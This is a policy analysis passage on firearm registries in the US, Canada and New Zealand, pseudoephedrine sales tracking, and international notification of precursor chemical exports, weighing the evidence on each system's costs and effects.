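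The Inspector General's 2007 review followed complaints from owners about this risk, and it found that the database was badly run. New staff had no comprehensive manual. Searches could miss old records with blank fields, and the system sometimes listed the wrong owner or created two records for one weapon. If a form covered several weapons, changing the entry for one could change the entries for all of them.

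The review also surveyed 299 ATF inspectors, who compare the registry with dealers' stock. Of these, 139 said they found a discrepancy "always" or "most of the time". The error was in the registry always or most of the time according to 133 inspectors, while six said the dealer was at fault most of the time. Dealers could usually resolve a discrepancy by producing their paperwork, but about a quarter needed further research by ATF.

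These answers do not show what share of entries were wrong, and it could have been small. If 1% of entries were wrong at random, an inspector checking 100 weapons would find at least one error 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the registry then held almost 2 million weapons, so even a 1% error rate would have meant nearly 20,000 wrong entries.

An owner's best protection is a copy of the approved form. A writer on the gun-law blog Of Arms and the Law (2005) recalled a late-1970s raid on Curtis Earl, a dealer and collector. Agents piled up the guns that their records showed as unregistered. Earl fetched his copies of the forms, and every gun went back on the rack. An heir who couldn't find a dead relative's papers would find it much harder to prove that the guns were registered.

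The Inspector General found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution, and a trade association it asked for examples provided none. Prince Law Offices' *OIG Documents Reveal Issues with the ATF’s National Firearms Registration and Transfer* (2017) nevertheless claims that the government has convicted people whose guns may have been registered. The review is reassuring about dealers, whom inspectors visit and who tend to keep paperwork. It is less so about private owners, because if ATF had lost an entry and the owner had lost the form, nothing would distinguish the wrongful conviction from a valid one.

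ATF now says that each record is accurate, though its totals have a margin of error. Some of the totals are wrong. For 2026, ATF lists 59,379 approved transfers of short-barrelled rifles but only 26,028 finished applications, even though every approved application counts as finished.

### Crimes with registered weapons

Nobody seems to have published a count of crimes committed with registered weapons. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), another article for Everytown's website, cites at least five mass shootings with short-barrelled AR-15 rifles and several well-known shootings with silencers, including the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. Lickenbrock does not say whether any of the weapons were registered, so we cannot tell from these examples whether registration failed or the killers avoided it.

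Figures from the 2007 review suggest that licensed businesses mostly obeyed the act. Between 2000 and 2006, prosecutors charged only 15 of them with violating the act and no other law. But that is little evidence about violence by private owners.

Even if registered machine guns are rarely used in crime, registration may not be the main reason. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from possessing any machine gun that was not already lawfully possessed. Collectors now compete for a fixed supply, which pushes prices above what most robbers would pay.

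The owners are also an unusual group, because someone with a criminal record, or planning a crime, is unlikely to send ATF their fingerprints. ATF approved 97% of the silencer transfers it finished processing in 2026, so the vetting probably works more by deterring people than by rejecting them. An ordinary background check would stop some of the same people without any registry. With registration, owners also know that the weapon can be traced to them and that they cannot quietly sell it.

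Silencers would be a better test of registration than machine guns, because factories never stopped making them for civilians. The registry listed 7,471,189 silencers in November 2026. Researchers could now compare criminal use of silencers between states that still require federal approval and states that don't. The tax is gone in both groups and shops can buy new stock, so price and scarcity should matter less than they do for machine guns. The comparison would need data from before October, since states that keep the requirement probably have stricter gun laws generally. Police would also need to record whether each silencer they recover is registered.

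### Machine guns outside the registry

The closed registry of machine guns has not kept automatic fire away from criminals, who can convert a semi-automatic gun with a small illegal device, often called a switch. ATF explained in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that the law treats the device itself as a machine gun, so it falls under the strictest part of the act, but criminals get the devices without registering them.

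ATF recovered 814 machine gun conversion devices between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 over the next five years, according to beSpacific's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*. A separate count, of suspected devices that police recovered and ATF then traced, rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, according to ATF. Chicago police recovered 81 in 2020 and 604 in 2024.

Some of this increase may reflect officers learning to recognise the devices and sending more of them to ATF. But the devices also made up 1,704 (55%) of the 3,122 illegal firearms that ATF recovered in its own trafficking investigations between 2017 and 2021.

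Many of these parts came from abroad. In 2019, federal authorities suspected that thousands had entered the country illegally from China and that some had reached convicted felons, as Glover (2019) reported for CNN. Closing the list in 1986 limited the supply of registered machine guns, but it could not stop a foreign seller from mailing a small part to a buyer who would never apply for approval.

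The act still helps once police find a device. Possessing an unregistered machine gun is a crime in itself, so prosecutors can charge the person holding it without working out who made it or how that person got it.

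## Registering every rifle and shotgun in Canada, and New Zealand's later registry

The US National Firearms Act covers only a few kinds of weapon, and federal law forbids a national registry of ordinary guns. Canada had required owners to register handguns since 1934, and its Firearms Act of 1995 extended this requirement to long guns (rifles and shotguns), millions of which were already in people's homes. Parliament abolished long-gun registration in 2012. New Zealand opened its own registry in 2023, and by mid-2026 nearly two-thirds of the country's licensed gun owners had joined.

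Canadian gun owners had to get a licence, which involved a background check, by the start of 2001 and register each gun by the start of 2003. Anyone who sold or gave away a gun needed official approval for the transfer, and the new owner received a new certificate. Alberta challenged the law with the support of several other provinces, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2000. The court reasoned that without registration the government could not check that people receiving guns had licences. The *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) quotes this part of the ruling. The evaluation is from the RCMP, the national police force, which had run the programme since 2006.

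### From C$119 million to C$1 billion

In 1994 the Department of Justice expected to spend C$119 million over five years and recover C$117 million of it in fees. The cost forecasts then rose quickly, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The final figure in the table comes from the Office's follow-up audit, *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006).

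| Date of figure | Period covered | Cost before fees (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994, forecast | First five years | 119 |
| May 1998, forecast | 1995–96 to 2002–03 | 544 |
| February 2000, forecast | 1995–96 to 2002–03 | 764 |
| May 2000, forecast | 1995–96 to 2004–05 | Over 1,000 |
| March 2005, reported spending | 1995–96 to 2004–05 | 1,045 |

Fees recovered only C$99 million, which left a net cost of C$946 million.

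The billion dollars that critics often quote as the price of the registry also paid for licensing. In 2008–09, the RCMP planned to spend C$22.3 million on registration, about C$3 for each registered gun, out of a total budget of C$86.5 million. So the registry was fairly cheap to run once established, and most of the trouble came from building and filling it.

The application forms were one cause of the overrun. Officials had expected errors or omissions in 40% of gun registrations and 20% of licence applications, but about 90% of applications had them. Staff therefore had to contact far more owners than planned. The department had budgeted C$4.60 to process a registration, but by 1996 it had raised this to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun. The forms asked for more detail than officials needed to classify most guns, partly because the system was also meant to help criminal investigations.

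The department also started building its computer system before the government had settled the regulations. By 1999 it had ordered more than 1,000 changes to the system. Even a small change to a form could take three to six months and cost millions of dollars. By March 2005, the system had cost almost C$190 million to build and run.

In 2001 the department decided to replace this system, although Parliament was about to change the law again. In March 2003 the contractor finished what it had originally agreed to build, but officials expected the new rules to make it obsolete. They put the project on hold, and the delay cost another C$30.6 million over two years. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the department had repeated its earlier mistake.

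Politics also raised the programme's cost to the federal government. Five provinces refused to administer it, so the federal government had to run it there. It also reduced, waived and refunded fees, and in 2004 it abolished the charges for registering and transferring guns. These changes made it easier for owners to comply, but the original budget had relied on the fee revenue.

### Finding guns that people already owned

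A shop can register a new gun before the customer takes it home. But the government depends on the owner to register a rifle that has been in a cupboard for 30 years, and it may not know that the rifle exists.

Canadian officials didn't know how many guns there were to register. They first assumed there were about three million owners and seven million guns, then cut this to 2.2 million owners and 5.9 million guns. By 2001 their estimate was 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns. Owners were also slow to respond. By 1999, about 6% of the expected owners had applied for a licence, and they had registered less than 3% of the expected guns.

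By March 2009 the registry held 7.36 million guns, of which 6.69 million were "non-restricted", the category for most long guns. The total was 93% of the 2001 estimate, but true coverage was probably lower, because some of those guns had entered the country since 2001. Police seizures provide a separate check. According to the RCMP, 46.5% of the non-restricted guns that police reported seizing after November 2008 were registered. Seized guns are not typical of all guns, but police were more likely to encounter an unregistered gun than the totals suggest.

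Many of the entries were also unreliable. To meet the 2003 deadline, officials accepted incomplete descriptions and planned to correct them when each gun next changed hands. By October 2004 they had verified only 27% of registered guns. Over roughly the next year, owners transferred almost 142,000 guns that nobody had verified. Checks at transfer found the wrong make for 12% of these and the wrong serial number for 3%. Verifying the rest at that pace would have taken decades. Volunteers did much of the verification, and they could verify their own guns.

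A government could avoid a mass deadline by requiring registration only when an owner sells a gun, but the registry would fill slowly because it would add guns only as they were sold. If one in 20 existing guns were sold at random each year, the registry would cover only about 40% of them after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Guns that families never sell would stay unregistered.

Canada also struggled to act on the records it had. Between July and October 2005, officials revoked the registrations of 2,653 guns because their owners' licences had expired, but they did not know what had happened to 62% of these guns. Almost a quarter of revocation notices were undeliverable, and until 2008 police had no duty to report the guns they seized.

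A new government that opposed long-gun registration took office in 2006 and announced an amnesty to give some unregistered owners time to comply without being prosecuted. It then extended the amnesty repeatedly, at least until May 2010, while trying to abolish the requirement. People the RCMP interviewed generally believed that owners no longer had to register. A single amnesty can bring in people who missed a deadline, but repeatedly extending this one while seeking repeal gave owners a good reason to wait.

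### What police used it for

Supporters often cited the number of times police consulted the system, which rose from 1,811 a day in 2003 to 9,806 in 2009. Gary Mauser, a retired professor who supported repeal, objected in testimony to a parliamentary committee that this figure covered a wider police database (openparliament.ca, *C-391*, 2010).

Mauser's argument had some merit. Of the daily searches in 2009, 6,722 were by name, 2,606 by address and only 271 by serial number. A name search could reveal a person's long guns, but it also showed whether the person had a licence, which police could still check after repeal. Several forces had also set their computers to search the firearms system automatically whenever an officer looked someone up in the main police database, so the count includes many searches that no officer had specifically chosen to make.

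The RCMP's evaluation has better evidence of usefulness, though the force was judging its own programme. In one case, a man had reportedly pointed a rifle at a co-worker and threatened to kill him. The registry listed nine long guns in the man's name, so police knew how many to look for, and they recovered all nine. In Quebec, a family asked police to remove a suicidal relative's guns. Officers learned from the registry how many to collect, but they also found unregistered ones.

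The registry was less helpful to officers approaching a house. It could warn them of a gun, but they could not assume the house was safe if it listed none, and some officers told the evaluators that they ignored the registry for this reason. In a survey of trained users, 81% said the search results had been beneficial in major operations, but the evaluators did not establish how often a search changed what an officer did.

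The Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police defended the registry in 2009, arguing that all guns are potentially dangerous and that owners should be accountable for them. The evaluation supported this view and recommended keeping the full registry. It noted that ten of the 13 police officers shot dead in the previous decade had been killed with long guns. It also argued that without registration, police would have to trace guns through shops' records, as in the United States.

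Many owners thought the registry was a waste of money and felt the government was blaming them for a few school shootings. Some suspected it was a step towards confiscation. Owners also argued that "criminals don't register their firearms". Seizure figures only partly support this, since nearly half of the non-restricted guns that police seized were registered. But police also take guns from people in a mental health crisis or a domestic dispute, so the figures don't measure how many registered guns criminals used.

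### Did fewer people die?

Gun deaths in Canada fell by about 12% between 2001 and 2004, according to the RCMP. Almost the entire fall was in suicides. Their share of gun deaths fell from 79% to 76%, while the share of homicides rose from 19% to 22%. Because total gun deaths also fell, there were about 67 gun suicides in 2004 for every 79 in 2001, while the number of gun homicides barely changed.

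Registration could have contributed to this by helping police remove guns from people at risk. Deaths from long guns also fell by about 16%, compared with 8% for handguns, which had already been registered for decades. But people mostly used long guns for suicide, so a general fall in suicide could have produced the same pattern. Four years of data are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the evaluators did not try to separate the law's effect from those of other social and legal changes.

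The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians pointed to large falls in gun suicides and killings by intimate partners since 1995. Some of the decline cannot be due to long-gun registration, which only began in December 1998. The 1995 legislation also introduced longer sentences and universal licensing, with a review that included notifying the applicant's partner. Licensing may have prevented more deaths than registration did, because it could stop a dangerous person from buying a gun. Registration applied throughout Canada, so no province could serve as a comparison.

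### Repeal and the destruction of the records

Parliament ended long-gun registration on 5 April 2012. Owners still needed licences and still had to register handguns and other restricted weapons. The repeal act required officials to destroy the long-gun records, as the RCMP's *Audit of the Destruction of Hard Copy Records* (2014) describes.

Quebec went to court to save the electronic data, according to another RCMP audit. The province lost in the Supreme Court in 2015 and opened its own long-gun registry in 2018. Many Quebec owners therefore had to re-register guns they had already declared to the federal government. Destroying the records protected owners from later misuse of the data, but it also discarded the most expensive part of the system.

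### New Zealand's five-year deadline

New Zealand's registry opened on 24 June 2023 as one of the reforms that followed the 2019 Christchurch terrorist attack. Owners have up to five years to register their guns, but some events, such as buying or selling a gun, mean they must register sooner. Registration is online and free, according to Inside Government, a New Zealand news site.

New Zealand owners had registered 400,000 guns by May 2025, according to Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*. In June 2026 the total was 683,435, and 138,115 of the country's 219,955 licence holders (63%) were on the registry, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026) showed 715,982 registered guns by the end of August.

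Police expect the registry to hold 1.1 million guns by the deadline in mid-2028. It would reach about that total if the remaining licence holders owned five guns each, the average so far. Owners registered about 680 guns a day between May 2025 and June 2026, but 465 a day over the next ten weeks. If the slower pace continued, the total would be just over a million. People who register late may own fewer guns, so a shortfall would not prove that people were disobeying the law.

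New Zealand had a large advantage over Canada because it already licensed gun owners, so officials knew whom to contact and could measure how many had responded. Canada tried to license its owners and register their guns in the same few years. New Zealand also did not rely on registration fees, and it had no provinces that could refuse to take part. Before opening the registry, it responded to owners' comments by changing the draft rules to reduce the work involved.

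New Zealand's registry still has to win owners' trust. A local branch of Federated Farmers was only "cautiously supportive" and wanted tight security for gun owners' addresses, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Biting the firearm register bullet*. The government later ordered a review of whether the registry was improving public safety. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun policy, said that owners found registration difficult and worried about privacy, as reported in Inside Government's *Firearms Registry review begins*. She also cited concern that the registry was not addressing criminal use of guns.

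New Zealand's Parliament kept the registry when it replaced the gun laws in July 2026 but restricted what information officials could add, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026). Gunsmiths can now hold a pistol or restricted gun for 21 days, up from seven, before recording the transfer. That saves them paperwork on short repairs, but the registry may not show where the gun is for up to three weeks.

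A new regulator, separate from the police, took over in September (Xinhua, *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect*, 2026). McKee hopes that this separation will rebuild trust among owners. New Zealand is now changing both the rules and the agency in charge, and changes of this kind were expensive in Canada. The deadline is less than two years away, and about a third of licence holders still have to register.

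## Tracking pseudoephedrine sales in pharmacies

Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal US labs have used as the main ingredient of methamphetamine. Because buyers soon use up the medicine, US regulators record and limit purchases instead of keeping a registry.

American shops could sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription from 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). By 2004, law enforcement agencies were reporting more than 24,000 methamphetamine "lab incidents" a year, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). The term covers seizures of labs, dumpsites, chemicals and glassware. Most of the labs were small, and many were in homes, where they caused fires, burns and contamination.

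Congress had been trying to keep pseudoephedrine from illegal methamphetamine producers since 1988, but each law left a gap. The first covered bulk powder but not finished medicines. Later laws covered some tablets and larger retail sales but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers moved to whatever remained unregulated, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* Eventually many were buying cold medicine in ordinary shops.

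### An identity check for cold medicine

In 2004, Oklahoma became the first state to control pseudoephedrine sales, and more than 30 others had followed by November 2005. Congress then set a national minimum with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006.

Shops must keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The customer shows photo identification, writes their name and address in a log with the date and time, and signs it. The shop checks the entry, records the product and quantity, and keeps the log for at least two years, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's leaflet *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* (2008). One person may buy no more than 3.6 grams in a day and 9 grams in a month. States can be stricter, and by 2013 at least five had set lower monthly limits.

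DEA issued interim retail rules in 2006 and made them final only in December 2020, according to the Federal Register. DEA's *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act (CMEA) Virtual Diversion Awareness Training* (2025) shows that the agency was still running seminars for pharmacies and chemical companies on the rules in December 2025.

Like a gun dealer's Form 4473, a paper log stays in the shop until an investigator comes to read it. A customer could buy 3.6 grams from each of three pharmacies on the same afternoon. That would exceed both limits, but each log would show a lawful sale.

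### Refusing a sale in real time

By December 2012, 19 states were using shared databases that could block such a customer's purchase at the till. Seventeen of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), and seven more states were about to join it.

Suppose a woman buys 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine on Monday and another 3.6 grams on Tuesday. On Friday she crosses into a neighbouring state and asks for a 2.4-gram box. The pharmacist enters her details, and NPLEx adds up her purchases in all the participating states. The box would bring her total to 9.6 grams, so the system sends the pharmacist an alert to refuse the sale. Staff can generally override the alert if, for example, the customer threatens them.

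Manufacturers of the medicine pay for NPLEx through their trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, and states get it free. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to fund an alternative to prescription requirements. A study backed by the association predicted that requiring prescriptions would cut use of pseudoephedrine products by 83%, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). The association's president called NPLEx "a responsible alternative to a prescription requirement" in a statement carried by Drug Store News. GAO warned that the industry might not keep paying. Manufacturers would have less reason to fund the system if the threat of prescription laws faded.

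NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states in 2011 and blocked another 435,406, or 2.7% of attempts. In the first seven months of 2012, it recorded 18.7 million purchases in 17 states and blocked another 500,031, or 2.6% of attempts.

These figures are weak evidence of how much medicine the system kept out of labs. A parent buying for a family with colds can reach the limit, and NPLEx also blocks customers who are under age or have certain drug convictions. Someone who tries four pharmacies may add four blocks to the total and still get the medicine by sending a friend. The total also rises whenever another state joins. Organised buyers learn the limit and stay under it, so the system would record very few blocks if they had defeated it completely.

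### Smurfs and false names

People usually get round the limit by smurfing, in which many people each buy the permitted amount and then pool it. Investigators use the same word for splitting up cash deposits. Organisers recruited relatives, students, homeless people and pensioners, among others. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. Some brokers supplied Mexican trafficking organisations that had large labs in California.

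False identification makes smurfing harder to spot. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee led officers to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. They had bought over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine, and the tracking system had blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams.

Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have bought 648 grams in the same period, almost as much as the ring bought. So the false names were probably mainly for concealment. The ring bought roughly one month's allowance per name, so no name had to appear in the records as buying the maximum every month.

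Some investigators thought blocking sales made their work harder. Indiana and Tennessee had used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them. Exceeding the limit was an offence, so police could use the record to seek a search warrant. Once NPLEx began blocking these purchases, people who tried to exceed the limit were harder to identify, and police lost an easy way to justify searching a suspected lab.

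Police can still use the records in investigations. A Tennessee task force put a known suspect on a watch list, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. Other officers consulted the database only after finding a lab, to estimate how much medicine a suspect had diverted or identify shops that might have video of the purchase. But false IDs had made the data less reliable, and prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitness evidence before filing charges.

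GAO looked at lab incidents in the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest.

| State | Electronic tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Meth lab incidents fell after the first sales limits, then rose again while tracking was in force. The true 2011 figures may be higher than reported because the DEA had no money to clean up labs for much of that year, which gave local police less reason to report them.

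GAO blamed the increase in lab incidents on smurfing and on more users making small batches of methamphetamine themselves. It concluded that tracking had not reduced incidents, but it did not compare states that tracked sales with similar states that didn't, so the increase might have been larger without tracking.

Evidence from Australia is inconclusive. Queensland introduced a linked electronic record of pseudoephedrine sales, called Project STOP, in 2005. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed evaluations of it in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* The rate at which police detected labs fell slightly until mid-2008, then rose sharply over the following year, after reporting became mandatory. Arrests for supplying the drug increased, but arrests for producing it showed no clear change. The rise in detections may mean that the system was helping police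 find more of the existing labs, not that there were more labs.

### Cutting off the suppliers

Governments have had larger effects by acting higher up the supply chain, although these effects faded. In an early evaluation, published in 2003, James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu examined whether trends in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada changed after federal precursor rules took effect in 1989, 1995, 1996 and 1997. Admissions in California fell by 35% after the 1989 rule. After the 1995 rule, they fell by 48% in California and 71% in Arizona. The 1997 rule also preceded a sharp fall, but the 1996 rule had no clear effect, perhaps because large producers made little use of the products it covered.

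In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) welcomed the study but questioned its conclusions. Emergency departments were also recording fewer cases involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana in 1989, during a wider crackdown on drugs, so some of the fall in methamphetamine admissions might have had nothing to do with precursors. They also pointed out that the effects had almost disappeared within six to 24 months. A regulator should compare the total benefit over that period with the costs, which may continue for years.

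In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs*. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

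The price was back to normal within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months.

Reuter and Caulkins had objected that national price data showed no increase in 1995. The later study partly answers this objection, since a quarterly national average could hide such a brief increase. But it also complicates Cunningham and Liu's result, because the two studies were probably measuring largely the same event. The 1995 rule took effect in August, soon after the government closed the suppliers, and both studies report almost the same fall in California's hospital admissions, so it is hard to say how much the rule added.

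### Fewer labs, more imports

The pharmacy limits of 2004 to 2006 were a more modest intervention. Thirty-five states introduced them at different times, which gave Dobkin and colleagues a good way to test them. They compared each state's monthly results before and after its law with those of states that had not yet acted, allowing for existing trends in each state.

The laws cut the number of labs in a state by an estimated 36%. This is much less than the national fall in incidents, from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, because the decline had started before the laws. The number of labs fell by 32% in the smallest size group, 54% in the middle group and 22% in the largest, though the last figure could be due to chance. Total domestic production capacity fell by about 26%.

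These estimates come from labs that police discovered. If the purchase logs helped officers to find more of them, the real reduction was larger.

Methamphetamine became no harder to get, as far as the researchers could tell. Its price, which had averaged $49 a gram, did not change detectably, and its purity may have risen slightly. Workplace and hospital drug tests showed no fall in use. The workplace data ended in April 2006, too early to say much about states that acted late, but the hospital data continued to the end of 2007.

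DEA figures from 2004 help to explain this. DEA attributed 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States to domestic labs below the largest size class, and seizures at the south-western border suggested that imports supplied about 53%. Losing a quarter of domestic capacity would therefore have removed only about a tenth of total supply, which importers could have replaced.

Freylejer and Orr reached a different conclusion about price in 2023. They estimated that the state laws raised it by 30–35% near the Mexican border and by 40–55% in the states farthest away, according to Giommoni and colleagues. They also found that imports' share of the market rose from about 60% to 75–85% near the border and from 40% to 60–75% in the farthest states. This shift offset 62–83% of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused.

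By 2013, the DEA attributed about 80% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States to Mexican trafficking organisations. Mexico had banned pseudoephedrine in 2008, but producers there could turn to substitute chemicals. Methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania were 16 times as high in 2023 as in 2008, according to DEA data cited in *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. Seizures also depend on how hard police look, but prices were falling at the same time, which suggests that supply had grown. In its 2025 threat assessment, the DEA still described the cartels' synthetic drugs, "chiefly fentanyl and methamphetamine", as a dire threat, according to The Intelligencer's *DEA* (2025).

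In a review covering several countries and drugs, Giommoni and colleagues classed 14 of 37 precursor interventions as effective. These were both closures of rogue companies, five of the ten wholesale rules and only seven of the 25 retail rules. Several of the retail rules were classed as effective because the number of drug labs fell, with no evidence that people used less of the drug. In the review, controls tended to fail when they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, when they targeted small operations, or when suppliers found new sources and routes.

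### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. The rule makes smurfing harder because each recruit needs a prescriber's approval. Police in both states told GAO that they knew of no lab supplied through forged or improper prescriptions.

GAO compared Oregon with a group of other states between 2000 and 2010, adjusting for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. It estimated that the prescription rule reduced the rate of lab seizures by more than 90%. This is probably an overestimate. Incidents in Oregon fell by nearly 63% in 2005, before the rule took effect, so few labs were left to eliminate. In neighbouring Washington, which didn't require prescriptions, incidents fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011. GAO's second method also indicated a reduction, but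 it fitted the earlier data too poorly to show the size.

In 2012, James Cunningham and colleagues compared Oregon with its neighbours and found no clear effect from the prescription rule. They attributed a 47% fall to an earlier Oregon rule on shop sales.

The evidence for Mississippi is stronger. Cunningham's team estimated that the state's prescription rule cut lab seizures by about 50%, and a separate team, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, put the reduction at 77%, according to Giommoni and colleagues. The second team, which compared Mississippi with a weighted combination of other states, found no effect on the drug's price and thought production might move out of state.

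Buyers crossed state lines. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi identification. Some of these buyers must have been treating colds, but local police thought a substantial share of the medicine was going to meth labs. Arkansas responded by requiring a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or active-duty military ID. Alabama passed a law requiring one from residents of prescription-only states. Electronic tracking couldn't stop smurfing, but it showed officials where people were evading a neighbouring state's stricter rule.

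### The burden on buyers and pharmacies

Each buyer gives up a little time and privacy, and pharmacies must train staff, certify to the DEA that they follow the rules, and keep records. If the identity check and log added one minute per purchase, the 15.5 million purchases in NPLEx in 2011 would have taken about 258,000 extra hours, nearly all of them spent on sales that the system allowed.

But small labs harm the people around them, even when they supply little of the market, and they cost the public money. The DEA spent over $142 million cleaning them up between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with labs between 2007 and 2011, and their foster care cost about $70 million. A sales limit that prevents a third of labs could easily be worth the minute it adds for customers at the counter, even if just as many people use the drug. The case for adding real-time refusal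 is weaker, because no study here shows that it reduced the number of labs further.

Prescription rules put a heavier burden on buyers. In Mississippi, which adopted one, recorded sales and prescriptions fell from 748,743 units in 2009 to 191,008 in 2011, a drop of 74%. These figures leave out non-prescription sales at Walmart, which doesn't share its data. Some of the sales that disappeared had presumably been going to meth labs, but nobody knows how many.

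Sales of phenylephrine, the decongestant in many unrestricted cold medicines, fell by 4%, although they should have risen if honest customers had switched to it. Product recalls may have contributed, but the manufacturers' association itself says phenylephrine is a poor substitute for many people. Some former pseudoephedrine buyers may have gone without treatment.

Officials and doctors' groups in the two states reported few complaints and no large increase in workload, partly because patients could often get a prescription by phone. People without insurance probably paid the most, since they might have to cover the full cost of an appointment for a blocked nose, but neither state had surveyed its residents to confirm this.

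## International notice of precursor chemical shipments

Limits on cold medicine apply only to retail sales. Large drug producers buy chemicals by the ton, often from another country, and the rules for that trade come mainly from the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking. The convention came into force in November 1990 (United Nations, 1988), and 191 states and the European Union have since joined.

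Under the convention, a government can ask exporting countries to notify it before a controlled chemical leaves for its territory, in time for it to object. This pre-export notification is a kind of transfer report, filed by the exporting country's government rather than the seller.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the convention applies to the chemicals listed in two tables. Table I contains mostly chemicals that producers turn into drugs, and Table II contains mostly solvents and acids with large industrial markets. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 elected experts, monitors compliance and recommends additions to the tables. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of member states, votes on them. After the additions of December 2024, the tables held 51 chemicals, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025).

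States must monitor the manufacture and distribution of these chemicals at home and watch international trade for suspicious orders. Each year they must tell INCB what they have seized and how traffickers obtained it. They must also send pre-export notifications to any government that has formally asked for them. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked, and exporting states have no duty to notify the others.

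### One shipment in PEN Online

INCB launched PEN Online in March 2006 so that governments could exchange these notices in real time. In May 2024, for example, India used it to notify Kenya of a planned export of 500 kg of pseudoephedrine, with details of the exporting and importing companies. Kenyan officials objected because the buyer had no import permit, and the Indian authorities began investigating.

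Officials can also compare an order with the importing country's estimate of how much it legitimately needs in a year. INCB collects these estimates for pseudoephedrine and three other precursors of amphetamine-type drugs. If an order would take a country's imports above its estimate, officials have a reason to ask questions.

If Kenya had not replied, India could have let the shipment go ahead. Article 12 requires notice but not consent, and it sets no reply period. INCB asks importing governments only to respond "in a timely manner, where necessary". Silence may therefore mean that officials checked the order and were satisfied, or that nobody looked at it.

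China reverses this default for certain chemicals and destinations. The exporter needs a "non-objection letter" before shipping, so the sale cannot go ahead without a reply. In May 2024, China extended this requirement to 24 more chemicals that the convention does not cover.

In the year to 1 November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices through PEN Online. Importing governments objected to 8% of them (roughly 2,750), up from 5% the year before. Most objections were about administrative problems, and governments later released the majority of the shipments. The number of objections is therefore a better measure of the burden on lawful trade than of the number of traffickers caught.

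INCB measures how many notices governments view, which is a weaker test than how many they answer. Governments have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). About 75,000 have gone unread. INCB is particularly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities rarely or never view their notices.

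Some importing countries may be unable to see the notices sent to them. In the 2024 reporting year, exporters gave notice of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine shipments to 179 countries and territories, but only 169 had access to the system. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reported that more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through the platform in 2025, monitoring over 34,000 planned shipments. INCB's own slides from July 2025 list 170 with registered users, which is probably the better measure of how many can respond.

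### Three tons of a fentanyl precursor

In March 2025, governments used PEN Online to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a precursor of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. INCB estimated that producers could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl from it. Mishra puts this at between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of about two milligrams each.

INCB announced the case without naming the countries or companies, so outsiders cannot tell how officials recognised the order as suspicious or whether the buyer tried again elsewhere. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024, according to INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Four months before the case, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice.

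The history of this chemical shows how long listing can take.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | US authorities seize 2.5 tons on the way to Mexico |
| 19 March 2024 | The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes to list it |
| 3 December 2024 | International control takes effect |
| March 2025 | Governments stop the three-ton shipment |
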